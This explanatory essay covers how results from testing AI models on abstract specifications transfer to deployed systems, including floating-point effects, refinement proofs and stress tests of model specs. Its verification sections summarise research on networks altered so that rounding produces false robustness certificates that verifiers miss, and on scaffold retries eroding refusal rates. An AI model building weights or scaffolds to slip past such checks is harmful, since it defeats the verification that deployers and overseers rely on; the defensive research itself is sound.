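# Evaluating AI Systems on Abstract Specifications Before Deployment-Specific Testing

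## What exactly is tested when an AI model is tested?

Developers usually test an AI model before anyone knows where it will run or who will use it. The object they test is to some degree an abstraction. It may be a document that sets out how the model should behave, a mathematical function, or a bare copy of the model on the developer's own machines. The system that people eventually use also includes specific chips, serving software, instructions, tools and filters. Evaluating a model on an abstract specification means testing it without these components, in the hope that the results will still hold once someone adds them.

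In a hypothetical case, a laboratory gives a language model 1,000 harmful requests and reports that it declined 980 of them, a refusal rate of 98 per cent. A hospital then downloads the same model to help its staff with questions about medication. Its engineers compress the model to fit the hospital's existing chips, which come from a different maker than the laboratory's. They also place it inside an agent, a program that lets the model search patient records and draft orders over several steps before a person looks at the result.

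The hospital's safety officer wants to know what refusal rate to expect. The 98 per cent figure describes only how one combination of hardware and software responded to one set of requests, as scored by one rule, and the hospital has replaced most of those components. Some of the replacements may not affect the rate, but the officer cannot tell which ones from the figure alone.

### The layers of a deployed system

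A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Together with the architecture, which fixes how those numbers combine, they define the model. When people say two organisations run "the same model", they usually mean that both started from the same file of weights.

A language model's weights define a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and gives a probability for each token that could come next. The reference function is this function in exact arithmetic, with no hardware or software specified, and no machine computes it exactly in practice.

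A real machine has to store each number in a format with a fixed number of bits. Quantization, the hospital's form of compression, stores weights or intermediate values with fewer bits so that the model needs fewer computing resources. This changes the stored numbers, so a quantized copy computes a slightly different function from the original.

The next component is the hardware, the chip or group of chips that does the arithmetic. Chips of different designs may split a long sum in different ways, which changes the rounding, and only measurement can show how much this affects a model's answers. The inference engine is the software that runs a trained model on those chips; vLLM and SGLang are two open-source examples. The engine groups requests from many users into batches and chooses the numerical routines that process them.

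A language model continues a text, so a chat template turns the conversation into one, using fixed markers to separate the user's words from the model's. If a host gets the template wrong, the model receives text laid out differently from anything in its training. Sampling settings determine how the system picks each token from the model's probabilities. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token. Otherwise it draws at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens.

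The system prompt is text that the operator puts before every conversation, such as an instruction to answer only clinical questions. It is part of the function's input, and a published test may have used a different system prompt or none. The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools, memory or other model calls. The hospital's agent is a scaffold, and the model's output there can be an action, such as a change to a drug order, whereas in the laboratory it was only text on a screen.

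Safeguards are controls outside the weights, such as filters on requests and replies, limits on tools, and a pharmacist who must approve each order. A filter can stop a harmful request that the model would have complied with. Finally, the users are hospital staff, who ask about dangerous doses for good reasons. The mix of their questions determines how often the model receives requests like those in the laboratory's test set.

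A system's configuration is everything besides the weights that determines how it behaves, from number format to safeguards. The reference configuration is the one the evaluators used for the published test. They ran the test with a harness, a program that presents the tasks and scores the results. The harness's scoring rule also affects the final number. For example, a reply that gives a warning and then half an answer may count as a refusal under one harness and as compliance under another.

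### Three things called an abstract specification

An abstract specification can be a written statement of intended behaviour, such as a developer's document on when its model should refuse and when it should help. Reviewers can test such a document without a computer by looking for rules that conflict, or by giving several people the same hard case (a nurse asks for the fatal dose of a common painkiller) and seeing whether they reach the same verdict from the text. Reading the document will not show whether a trained model follows it.

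The model being tested can also mean the reference function. Because this function is a mathematical object, an analyst can try to prove, for example, that no input in a given set pushes an output past some bound. Such a proof covers inputs that nobody has tried, which no experiment can do. However, it applies to exact arithmetic, and the function outputs only next-token probabilities. Testing for refusals also requires a template, a rule for choosing tokens and a judge of what counts as refusing.

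People also use the phrase for the bare model in a reference configuration, with the weights loaded onto a particular machine, a particular template and settings, and usually none of the tools and filters of a finished product. Evaluators can experiment on this set-up by counting refusals or correct answers, repeating the run and calculating a margin of error. The laboratory's 98 per cent is a result of this kind. The set-up is "abstract" only because it leaves things out, and is otherwise as concrete as the hospital's system.

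### Platform-independent models

Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. In 2001, the Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that writes standards so that programs from different vendors can work together, proposed that developers describe what a program does separately from the technology that runs it. *Model Driven Architecture* (2001), by OMG's architecture board, uses "model" in a sense unrelated to machine learning, to mean a formal specification of a system's function, structure or behaviour. A specification is formal if it uses a language in which every construct has a defined meaning. Source code qualifies, but a sketch of boxes and arrows without such definitions does not.

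The board's example is a bank transfer, in which a specified amount must move from a customer's checking account to the same customer's savings account. These requirements hold whichever technology the bank uses. A specification that leaves out such technical details is a platform-independent model, and one that depends on a particular technology is a platform-specific model. OMG's members adopted the scheme as their base architecture in September 2001. According to OMG's *MDA Specifications*, software tools convert the platform-independent model into a platform-specific one and then into a working program, while the original stays stable as technology changes.

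One good laboratory test of an AI model would serve every customer if the weights were like the platform-independent model and the hospital's servers were merely a platform. That depends on whether the servers fit the board's definition of a platform, which is technical detail that is "irrelevant to the fundamental functionality of a software component". By that definition, any detail that changes what the software fundamentally does is not part of the platform. An engineer can write down the functionality of a bank transfer in a sentence and check an implementation against it, but nobody has a comparably exact statement of when a language model will refuse. Testers therefore have to find out whether the number format or the scaffold affects refusal, and calling these things "the platform" assumes that they don't.

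Critics within software engineering also complained that it was unclear what counted as the platform. The board admitted that the term refers to different things in different contexts. Fowler (2003), in *Platform Independent Malapropism*, pointed out that Java programmers already had platform independence if "platform" meant the hardware and operating system. OMG used the word to mean the programming environment instead, and in his view its own standards were as much a platform as the ones they abstracted from. He added that a developer could not write even a program that prints "Hello World" in those standards alone, since they defined no means of input or output. Clark, Sammut and Willans (2015), in *Applied Metamodelling*, objected that there may be several stages between the most abstract description and the most detailed, each platform-specific relative to the stage before it and platform-independent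 relative to the one after.

Other researchers kept the idea of platform independence but dropped the sharp line between independent and dependent designs. *Model-driven Development of Complex Software* (France and Rumpe, 2007) describes platform independence as a quality "measured in degrees". *On the Notion of Abstract Platform in MDA Development* (Almeida, Dijkman and colleagues, 2004) had already recommended that designers state the "abstract platform" at each level of independence, meaning the features that their design assumes in whatever will eventually run it. Its example is a service that lets users on different machines work together. A design with one central server looks independent of any technology, but if that server fails, the whole service fails unless the platform can keep replicas of it. The choice between a central server and a peer-to-peer network therefore already depends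 on the platform. The designers can describe the service only from the outside, or they can restrict themselves to platforms that provide highly available components and state that restriction.

That advice suits AI evaluation better than Fowler's dismissal does. The bare model in its reference configuration is highly specific compared with the reference function, but quite independent compared with the hospital's agent. A laboratory that publishes a refusal rate can list the conditions under which it was measured, such as 16-bit numbers, a certain chat template, an empty system prompt and no tools. The hospital can then mark which of these it has changed.

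### Rounding and the order of addition

Even arithmetic, which seems the safest thing to treat as part of the platform, makes any running copy differ from the reference function. Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, a kind of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Goldberg's 1991 tutorial, *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic*, begins with the fact that infinitely many real numbers must fit into a finite number of bits, so most calculations need rounding. Rounding affects even simple numbers such as 0.1, which has no exact binary form.

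Saylor Academy's *Floating Point Arithmetic and Error Analysis* explains that the IEEE 754 standard requires a machine to carry out each operation as if it computed the exact result and then rounded it to the nearest number it can store. Goldberg notes that two machines that support the standard will therefore produce identical bits for basic operations such as addition. Their results for a sum of several terms can still differ, because each step rounds the running total.

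The common 64-bit format shows how. It keeps 53 binary digits, so it can store every whole number up to 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) but only the even ones just above. Now compute 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. If the machine works from the left, it first needs 2⁵³ + 1, which is odd and lies exactly halfway between two numbers that it can store. The usual rule for ties selects 2⁵³, the 1 disappears, and the subtraction leaves 0. If the machine starts with 1 − 2⁵³ instead, it can store that result exactly, and adding 2⁵³ gives the correct answer, 1. (Under a rule that always rounds upward, working from the left gives 2.)

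Language models depend on sums with thousands of terms, and the order in which a computer adds the terms can change the total. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero. The company also repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, and every bit matched each time. The computation that turns input tokens into next-token probabilities normally contains no step that depends on which of the chip's cores finishes first. The company therefore disputes many engineers' explanation for why the order varies in practice, which is that the cores finish at unpredictable moments and so their partial sums arrive in unpredictable order.

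Commercial services can return different answers to the same question even under greedy decoding, and the company attributes this to batch size. Numerical routines may split a sum differently for a small batch than for a large one, and batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests at that moment. Other users' traffic can therefore change the rounding in a reply. When the company computed one row of a matrix product alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the results differed by up to 1,669, a small difference given that the running totals in those sums can reach about a billion.

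Such an error does not change which token is chosen when one is clearly ahead. When two tokens are almost tied, it can swap them, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different word. If one token begins a refusal and the other begins an answer, the swap changes whether the model refuses the request. Over 1,000 requests, changes in opposite directions may cancel out, so the refusal rate can stay the same while individual replies change.

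### Capability, propensity and transfer

A capability is what a system can do under some conditions, while a propensity is what it tends to do under given conditions. For example, the ability to work out a lethal dose is a capability, but the tendency to withhold it from an anonymous stranger is a propensity, which is what a refusal rate measures.

Capabilities and propensities call for different reasoning. A clear success is enough to establish a capability, but a failure establishes much less, because a better prompt or an extra tool might have produced a success. A propensity is how often a system behaves a certain way over some range of situations, and it depends on the model, scaffold and context together. If the situations change, the old frequency is an estimate of the new one only if someone can give a reason why the change should not matter. If a laboratory found that the model could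 calculate a lethal dose, the hospital has reason to assume that its own copy may be able to as well, though compression might have damaged the skill. A finding that the model could not do so is weaker evidence about the hospital's agent, since its search tool may supply the missing facts.

A result transfers when it also holds, within a stated margin, in another configuration. Several losses that are each within the margin can add up to more than it allows. Suppose the hospital will accept any refusal rate within two percentage points of the published 98 per cent. Its engineers test the compressed copy and find 96.5 per cent. They lose another 1.5 points when they move it to the hospital's chips, and 1.5 more when they put it inside the agent. Each version passes when they compare it with the one before, but the finished system refuses only 93.5 per cent of the requests. The engineers would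 have caught the loss by comparing the finished agent directly with the laboratory's figure. Goldberg raised the same problem about programmers who treat two numbers as equal whenever they differ by less than some tolerance. If *a* is close to *b*, and *b* is close to *c*, *a* and *c* can still be too far apart.

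## When does a result proved about an abstract description hold for the system built from it?

If the abstract description permits every run of the built system, then any property shared by all permitted runs also holds for every run of the system, and nobody needs to test for it again. Error also cannot build up from one step to the next, the way it did when the hospital's engineers lost 1.5 points of refusal rate with each change to their system.

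The hard part is showing that the system has no runs other than those the description allows. Even that doesn't guarantee that some properties, including secrecy, carry over to the system, because they depend on how its runs compare with one another.

### Refinement and simulation

*The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) treats a specification as a set of permitted runs, where a run is the sequence of states a system passes through. Specification A implements specification B if B permits every externally visible run that A permits. A working program is a very detailed specification in this sense. Computer scientists call the step from a general description to a more detailed one refinement.

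Comparing a description with the program built from it requires a rule for translating between them. If a register holds the number −3 in the description and the program's memory holds a string of bits, we need to know how the bits encode integers to tell whether the two agree. Hidden state makes this harder. For example, a queue is naturally described as the sequence of items waiting in it, but the program may keep those items in an array.

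Abadi and Lamport handle this with a refinement mapping, a function that takes each state of the program to a state of the description. It must preserve the externally visible part of the state, and it must map every step of the program to either a permitted step of the description or no change. For the queue, the function reads the array and returns the sequence of items. With such a function, an engineer can mostly check the program one step at a time, without reasoning about whole runs that may never end. The mapping allows for no change because a program often takes many small steps to complete one step of the description, whose state repeats in the meantime. This repetition is called stuttering, and Abadi and Lamport consider only descriptions in which adding or removing it makes no difference.

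A correct program may have no refinement mapping, so failing to find one doesn't show that the program is wrong. One of Abadi and Lamport's examples has two clocks that show hours and minutes but hide the seconds. The description's clock advances one second per step, and the program's advances ten. Both show the same times, but the program changes its display every six steps and the description every sixty, so no function of the program's state can supply the missing steps. The remedy is to add a bookkeeping variable that slows the program down without affecting the display. Abadi and Lamport proved that variables of this general kind are always enough if the specifications meet three technical conditions, and *Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications* later removed two of those conditions with a more powerful kind of variable.

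Simulation is a looser relation, in which one program state may correspond to several states of the description. In *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, Grumberg (2002) requires that corresponding states agree on the facts of interest, and that for every step the program can take, the description can take a step to a corresponding state. The description may have steps that the program lacks.

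Engineers can also use simulation in the other direction and derive the description from the program. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, do this by merging program states that differ only in details they want to ignore. For example, they might keep only a number's remainder after division by 5. A merged state can take every step that any of its members could, so the merged model includes all the program's runs and may include others. They checked a program that multiplies 16-bit numbers by using remainders for 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32, which together determine any 16-bit number. The check took just under 30 minutes on a workstation of the time, whereas checking the same formulas on the unmerged program was impractical.

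Merging usually adds runs that the program cannot perform. If every run of the merged model has a property, the program has it too. If some run lacks the property, that run may be one of the extra ones, so Grumberg advises putting some detail back into the model and checking again. An evaluator who finds a fault in an abstract description therefore needs to investigate whether the system has it too.

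### An agent that must ask before it acts

Suppose the hospital writes a short description of its agent. When a member of staff asks the agent to change a drug order, it asks the pharmacist and waits for a decision. If the pharmacist approves, the agent changes the order and tells the member of staff. If the pharmacist declines, it leaves the order alone and tells the member of staff. At any point before it answers, it may pass the conversation to a human colleague. Suppose also that the engineers have shown that each step of the built agent corresponds to a step the description permits.

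If "the agent never changes an order without asking" is proved about the description, it also holds for the built agent. This is a safety property in the technical sense, meaning that it forbids some bad event. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) adopts an earlier definition, under which an observer must be able to detect the bad event after a finite time and nothing later can undo it. An unapproved change to an order meets both conditions. No run that the description permits contains such a change, so no run of the built agent does either.

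"The agent eventually answers every request" is a liveness property, which requires a good event to happen at some point. No finite part of a run can refute it, since the answer might still come. If the pharmacist's inbox is full, for example, the question never arrives and the agent waits for ever. The description permits every step the agent took, so an engineer who compares only finite logs with it will find nothing wrong.

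To catch the stall, the engineers have to compare complete, infinite runs. Abadi and Lamport treat a system that stops as one that repeats its last state forever, so the stalled agent has a complete run that contains no answer. However, their state machines always allow a state to repeat, so a list of permitted steps can never rule out stalling. The description needs an extra condition, such as "every request eventually receives an answer", and the engineers must prove that the built agent meets it. Without such a condition, an agent that never does anything counts as a correct implementation, because it never changes an order without asking.

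Merging states can also hide a deadlock. If a state where the program is stuck is merged with one that has a way out, the merged state has a way out. Clarke and colleagues therefore warn that ruling out deadlock requires proving a stronger property, that the program makes progress. According to a footnote, one of the three thinks people should prove this anyway, because he or she prefers systems that will do something useful to systems that might.

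The claim "A member of staff can reach a human colleague" need not carry over to the built agent, which may lack the required run even if the description permits it. The engineers could leave out the hand-over feature, and every remaining run would still be permitted. Grumberg states the general rule that if one model simulates another, claims about all runs carry over from the model with more behaviour to the model with less, and claims that some run exists carry over in the opposite direction. Both kinds carry over in both directions if the two models are bisimilar, which means that each can match every step of the other. But Clarke and colleagues found that an abstraction exact enough to preserve everything generally allows very little simplification.

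Existence claims also guard against statements that are true only because the situation they cover never occurs. Grumberg gives the example of the statement that every request leads to a grant. This is true of a system that never receives a request, so she pairs it with a check that a request can occur. The hospital has the same reason to confirm that its agent can reach the pharmacist. It has to check this on the built agent, because the answer cannot be determined from the description.

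A capability result is a claim that a certain kind of run exists. For example, "the model can work out a lethal dose" means that at least one run ends with the right number. The abstract description may permit such a run even if the built system has none. Proving that the system stays within the description doesn't rule this out, because the proof doesn't show which of the permitted runs the system has.

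### Secrets, averages and time

Suppose the agent also answers visitors, who must not learn a patient's diagnosis. Let the secret be 1 if the patient has a certain disease and 0 otherwise. Let the output be 1 if the agent lists afternoon visiting hours first and 0 if it lists morning hours first. The description allows either order, and the built agent happens to make its output equal to the secret.

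| Secret | Output | Does the description permit this run? | Does the built agent have this run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The description allows the agent to give the visiting hours in either order whatever the diagnosis is, so the order reveals nothing about the diagnosis. Every run of the built agent is one the description allows, yet a visitor who knows how the agent works can infer the diagnosis from the order.

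Clarkson and Schneider give essentially this counterexample, using a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs exist. An output of 1 with a secret of 1 is harmless only if the same output could also have occurred with a secret of 0. Clarkson and Schneider call a condition on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Removing runs from the set can make the condition fail. Engineers can therefore refine a secure system into an insecure one, as Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* notes.

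Compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code, cause the same problem in practice. Namjoshi and Tabajara (2019), in *Witnessing Secure Compilation*, point out that standard optimisations preserve what a program outputs for each input but can weaken its security. For example, a program might overwrite a password in memory before it exits. No output depends on that step, so a compiler may delete it to save time. In Namjoshi and Tabajara's method, the compiler produces evidence for each transformation, which a separate checker can use to confirm that the security property still holds.

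Averages are hyperproperties too. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a service contract that limits the mean response time over all of a system's runs, so no single run can show whether the system meets the contract. A refusal rate is also an average over runs. If a description permits the model either to refuse or to comply with some borderline request, an implementation that always refuses and one that always complies both satisfy it. The hospital's safety officer therefore could not learn the refusal rate from even a perfect proof of inclusion.

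Refinement does preserve a hyperproperty if removing runs can never violate it. One example is observational determinism, which requires that any two runs that look the same to a member of the public at the start continue to look the same. Removing runs cannot create a new pair that differs. The hospital could therefore repair its description by requiring the agent to list visiting hours chronologically. An agent that changed the order to match the diagnosis would then have a run that the description forbids. Clarkson and Schneider also show that engineers can check a condition on pairs of runs by running two copies of the system side by side and looking for a bad event in the pair. The hospital's engineers would give the two copies records that differ only in the diagnosis and look for any difference in what a visitor sees.

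The hospital's description does not include response time. Its runs are sequences of states, and a run in which the agent waits for one step is equivalent to one in which it waits for a million identical steps. Clarke and colleagues' programming language goes further and treats all computation as instantaneous, with a special instruction to mark the passage of time. Proofs about the description therefore do not establish that the agent answers within thirty seconds. Engineers can add a clock to the visible state, but they must then prove facts about the speed of the hardware and the number of people using it.

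Timing can also reveal secrets. If the agent takes longer over records that contain the diagnosis, a visitor who times the replies can identify those records even when the text is identical. Formal definitions of secrecy often leave such channels open. Clarkson and Schneider acknowledge that the version of observational determinism they use still lets information leak through whether a program finishes.

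### Proofs about neural networks

For neural networks, the abstract description is usually the reference function, and people usually want to prove robustness. An image classifier is robust at a given image if every image within a small distance of it gets the same label. A verifier is a program that tries to prove this for all the nearby images at once.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define two versions of the verification problem. Let *f*(*x*) be the list of values obtained by subtracting each other label's score from the correct label's score in exact arithmetic. The theoretical problem is to prove that every entry of *f*(*x*) is at least zero for every *x* within a given distance of the original input. The deployed problem replaces *f*(*x*) with *r*(*x*, *E*), where *E* is the environment, including the number format, hardware, software optimisations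 and order of operations. Because the order can vary between runs, *r*(*x*, *E*) is the set of all outputs that have some chance of occurring. The proof must then show that every entry of every output in that set is at least zero, for every *x* within the distance that the machine can represent.

A verifier is sound if everything it claims to have proved is true. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its claims are true of *f*, and practically sound if they are true of *r*. Theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness, because rounding generally makes the deployed outputs differ from the exact outputs of *f*. This breaks the argument, which requires the verifier's model to include the deployed network's behaviour. A verifier can try to restore that inclusion as Clarke and colleagues did, by replacing exact values with something coarser. If it uses ranges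 wide enough to contain every value the machine could produce, its model includes the deployed network's behaviour again.

Interval bound propagation is the simplest method of this kind. The verifier carries a lower and an upper bound through each operation, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the resulting range always contains the exact value. But the range may not contain the value the deployed network computes, because the network may add the same numbers in a different order.

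A short sum in the 64-bit format shows how this happens. The exact value of 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ is 2. A verifier that adds from left to right gets 2, then 2⁵³ + 2, then 2 again. The format can store each of these exactly, so rounding doesn't widen the verifier's range, and the final range contains only 2. If the deployed network instead starts with 2⁵³ and adds the 1s one at a time, each 1 is lost to rounding, and subtracting 2⁵³ leaves 0, which is outside that range. If the verifier had used the network's order, its range would have been 0 to 4, which contains both the exact result, 2, and the network's result, 0.

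Szász and colleagues prove the general version. If the environment always uses one known order, a verifier that follows it is practically sound. If the environment may use any order, for some order and some inputs the verifier's range misses a possible output. The verifier would be safe if it used the orders that produce the lowest and highest results, but simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first do not always find them. Szász and colleagues suspect that no efficient method does. More elaborate verifiers track formulas instead of ranges, but for a sum of fixed numbers they reduce to much the same calculation and have the same weakness. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help either, because the proof is then about *f* rather than the deployed system.

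To see whether this affects real tools, the researchers altered a network that recognises handwritten digits so that its behaviour depends on the environment it runs in. The altered networks labelled 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in some environments and 0.11 per cent in others. The accuracy of one of them rose from the low figure to the high one when it processed ten images at a time instead of one, on the same graphics chip with the same software.

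Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers (MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono) in ten set-ups, on 100 images each. No set-up detected the change in behaviour that depended on whether the precision was 32-bit or 64-bit. In three other networks, the behaviour depended on the order of operations. All ten set-ups caught the easiest of these, four caught the next and none caught the hardest. The researchers attributed the four successes to luck, such as ranges that were wider than necessary. The hardest network did not misbehave in any of the eight environments they tried, so the verifiers failed to cover an order of operations that was possible but not observed. The researchers argue that a verifier should cover it anyway, because nobody can confidently list every order that a complex system might use.

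### How much this matters for ordinary networks

Those networks were designed to mislead a verifier, but Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already shown that rounding can falsify a proof about an unaltered network. They trained two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for colour photographs, to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. For each classifier, they took 32 test images and dimmed each one until the verifier, MIPVerify, could only just certify it as robust. They then searched the certified region for an image that the running network labelled differently. They tested five implementations of each network, some on ordinary processors and some on graphics chips, and found such an image in 82 of 320 cases.

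Every implementation failed sometimes, but at different rates. A fast convolution method known for larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82 failures, while the simplest method on the same kind of chip accounted for 8. A proof about the reference function was therefore more reliable for some deployments of the same weights than for others.

Jia and Rinard's images were unusual because each lay extremely close to the point where the proof would have failed anyway, and MIPVerify certifies right up to that point. CROWN, a more conservative verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones, so the search had no proofs to disprove. CROWN produced a false proof only when Jia and Rinard designed a network to cause one.

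Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asks whether that sort of caution is enough in general. The certifiers he studies calculate a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the gap between two labels' scores can shrink as the image changes. If the gap at an image exceeds this limit times the permitted distance, no image within that distance can receive a different label. The limit is usually an overestimate, which one might hope would absorb any rounding.

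For ordinary networks, a result proved about the abstract description nearly holds for the system built from it. Murray found false certificates for three naturally trained models, but only for distances between roughly 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. At the distances people use (0.3 for the handwritten digits), a search through genuine 8-bit images found no false certificates. The search was incomplete, so this is good evidence but not proof.

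The result changed when Murray altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The altered digit model was still 98.33 per cent accurate, compared with 98.40 per cent before. The certifier, which was formally verified, approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. For the photograph model, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9 per cent of the total. In exact arithmetic the altered and original models are almost the same, so a certifier that analyses only the reference function cannot distinguish them.

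A deployer's confidence in such a proof should therefore depend on where the weights came from. If a trusted developer trained the network normally and the property was proved with some margin, rounding is unlikely to make it fail in the running network. The proof alone establishes little about the running network if the weights came from a stranger, who may have known which verifier the deployer would use.

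### Ways to close the gap

One solution is to stop using floating-point numbers. Jia and Rinard describe a scheme in which all intermediate values are multiples of one step size and all weights are multiples of another. Every exact sum of products is then a multiple of the two steps multiplied together. As long as the rounding error is less than half of that product, the program can round each result to the nearest multiple and recover the exact answer, regardless of the order of addition. Szász and colleagues also regard fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits after the point, as a way to get practically sound proofs. However, the developer must train and deploy a network that still works well under these restrictions, and the proof covers only that network.

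Another option is to fix the order of operations and build the same order into the verifier. Szász and colleagues proved that this works if the verifier also uses the deployed network's precision and rounding rules. This approach requires complete knowledge of the environment. It would also require numerical routines that keep the same order of operations at every batch size, and Thinking Machines found that ordinary routines don't. A host would need a new proof after updating its software.

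Engineers can also verify the deployed code itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks, does not record enough detail about how the calculation runs. In the few studies at this level, researchers therefore usually write the network as a C program and verify it like any other software, including the order in which it adds numbers. The proof carries over to the compiled machine code only if the compiler preserves that order.

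Murray's certifier leaves the order of operations unchanged and allows for the rounding error. It keeps the Lipschitz constant of the reference function and adds a separate limit on how much rounding could change the scores anywhere in the certified region. An image must pass by a large enough margin to cover both. The check takes milliseconds per image and rejects every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. It loses few valid certificates except on the photograph model, where measurements taken before deployment recover most of the loss. The method currently applies to fairly simple networks and assumes that every operation rounds to the nearest number. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that applies it.

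Murray compared it with ERAN, which he describes as the only other public verifier for networks of this size that is sound for floating-point execution. In 32-bit arithmetic, ERAN's GPUPoly certified almost nothing on four of five image models. That description is hard to reconcile with Szász and colleagues' results, in which ERAN's DeepPoly and DeepZ both missed two of the altered networks. The test was demanding because a verifier had to cover other precisions and any order of operations. "Sound for floating-point execution" can evidently mean different things, so a buyer needs to know which environments a given claim covers.

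In 2020, Jia and Rinard recommended that verifiers state what they require of the software that runs the network. They warned against instead proving robustness at a distance of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that this reduction is larger than the error.

### Why language models usually fail the premise

Murray cites recent work that applies Lipschitz-based certification to models with billions of parameters, so size may not be the main obstacle to proofs about language models. The greater problem is that the system people use has runs that the bare model does not. A run of the bare model starts with a text and ends with a reply, while a run of the hospital's agent includes searches, error messages from the records system, second attempts and changes to drug orders. A refinement mapping would have to match each state in the agent's run with a state of the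 bare model, but the bare model has no state that corresponds to a changed drug order.

If an evaluator treats each call to the model as a separate run, a result that holds for every possible input text would cover every call the agent makes, including those whose input contains a page of search results. But published refusal rates come from samples of requests, so they don't cover the inputs the agent produces outside those samples.

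Even a result that holds for every call to the model might not predict how the agent behaves. Suppose the model refuses a certain request 98 per cent of the time and the scaffold tries again whenever it gets no usable answer. If the attempts are independent, ten of them will produce at least one compliant reply about 18 per cent of the time. The agent then complies about nine times as often as the model does on a single call, even though the model behaves on each call exactly as the evaluators measured.

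Often the system's runs include all those of the description, and possibly more. If an agent's scaffold can pass messages to the model and return its replies, both unchanged, then the bare model's runs are among the agent's runs, provided the rest of the configuration is the same. By Grumberg's rule, claims that some run exists then carry over from the model to the agent, but claims about all runs do not. For example, if a laboratory finds that the model can work out a lethal dose, the agent can too, but finding that the model never volunteers one does not establish the same for the agent.

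Engineers can still prove some things about the agent by looking at the scaffold instead of the model. *Composing Specifications*, a paper on systems with several interacting parts, describes how to specify each component separately and prove that together they implement the higher-level description. Engineers could specify the model as a component that may output any text, which is certainly true of it. If the program that submits drug orders rejects every change that lacks a pharmacist's recorded approval, and the agent has no other way to reach the orders, then "never changes an order without asking" holds for any model on any chip. This method can't prove "refuses dangerous requests", because that depends on which text the model produces.

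## Can a written specification be tested before any system runs?

Developers write down when a model should refuse, but they use ordinary language, which a verifier can't use. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are the best-known examples. Before any system runs, people can check such a document for faults, which are fairly easy to find. They can also use a written description to predict how well a system will perform, but these predictions are rough, and the better ones require test results from the model itself.

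### Conflicts, gaps and ambiguities

*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as containing hard boundaries, defaults for when nobody has stated a preference, guidance for grey areas, and worked examples. Each section has an authority level (root, system, developer, user or guideline). If two principles conflict, the one from the higher level takes precedence, but this rule can't settle conflicts between principles at the same level.

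Suppose a hospital writes two rules of equal rank for the agent that talks to visitors. The agent must never tell a visitor whether a given amount of a drug could kill someone, and it must answer directly when a visitor asks whether a person is in danger. A visitor then writes that her father has just swallowed a packet of painkillers and asks whether that could kill him. A direct answer breaks the first rule, and telling her to call an ambulance without answering breaks the second.

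Let *A*(*x*) be the set of replies that the first rule permits in case *x*, and *B*(*x*) the set that the second permits. The rules conflict at *x* if the two sets have no reply in common. A reader can find this conflict without running a model, and any system the hospital installs will break at least one of the rules in this case.

The hospital could remove the contradiction by ranking the first rule above the second. That would make the document consistent, but the agent would have to withhold an answer from a frightened relative. It might be better to count "call an ambulance now" as a direct answer. Checking for consistency reveals the problem, but people still have to decide what the agent should do.

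A specification can also have gaps. The two sets may overlap but contain both excellent and useless replies, with nothing in the text to favour the excellent ones. Readers may also disagree about which replies a rule permits. For example, an off-duty nurse visiting her father may or may not be a "visitor". As *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out, the people and algorithms that rank a model's outputs during training then have to settle such questions. The specification's writers won't have chosen how the trained model behaves in these cases.

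A single case can prove that a specification written in ordinary language contains a conflict, but finding only harmless cases, however many, does not prove that it contains none. The search is therefore like a test for a capability, where a success establishes much more than a failure.

### Stress tests with existing models

Inventing such cases by hand is slow, so *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write them. The researchers started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and asked three models to write user requests that would force a trade-off between the two values in each pair. They also produced versions in which the user clearly favours one value. In one scenario, the user wants a paragraph for a board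 meeting that promises a 50 per cent saving from moving to the cloud, with no caveats. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, of which the researchers identified 300,000 that were sufficiently distinct.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered these requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and an automated step matched every reply to a point on the scale. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' scores, using whichever of the two values gave the larger figure, and counted 1.5 or more as high. For example, the standard deviation is 1.5 if six models score 6 and six score 3. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

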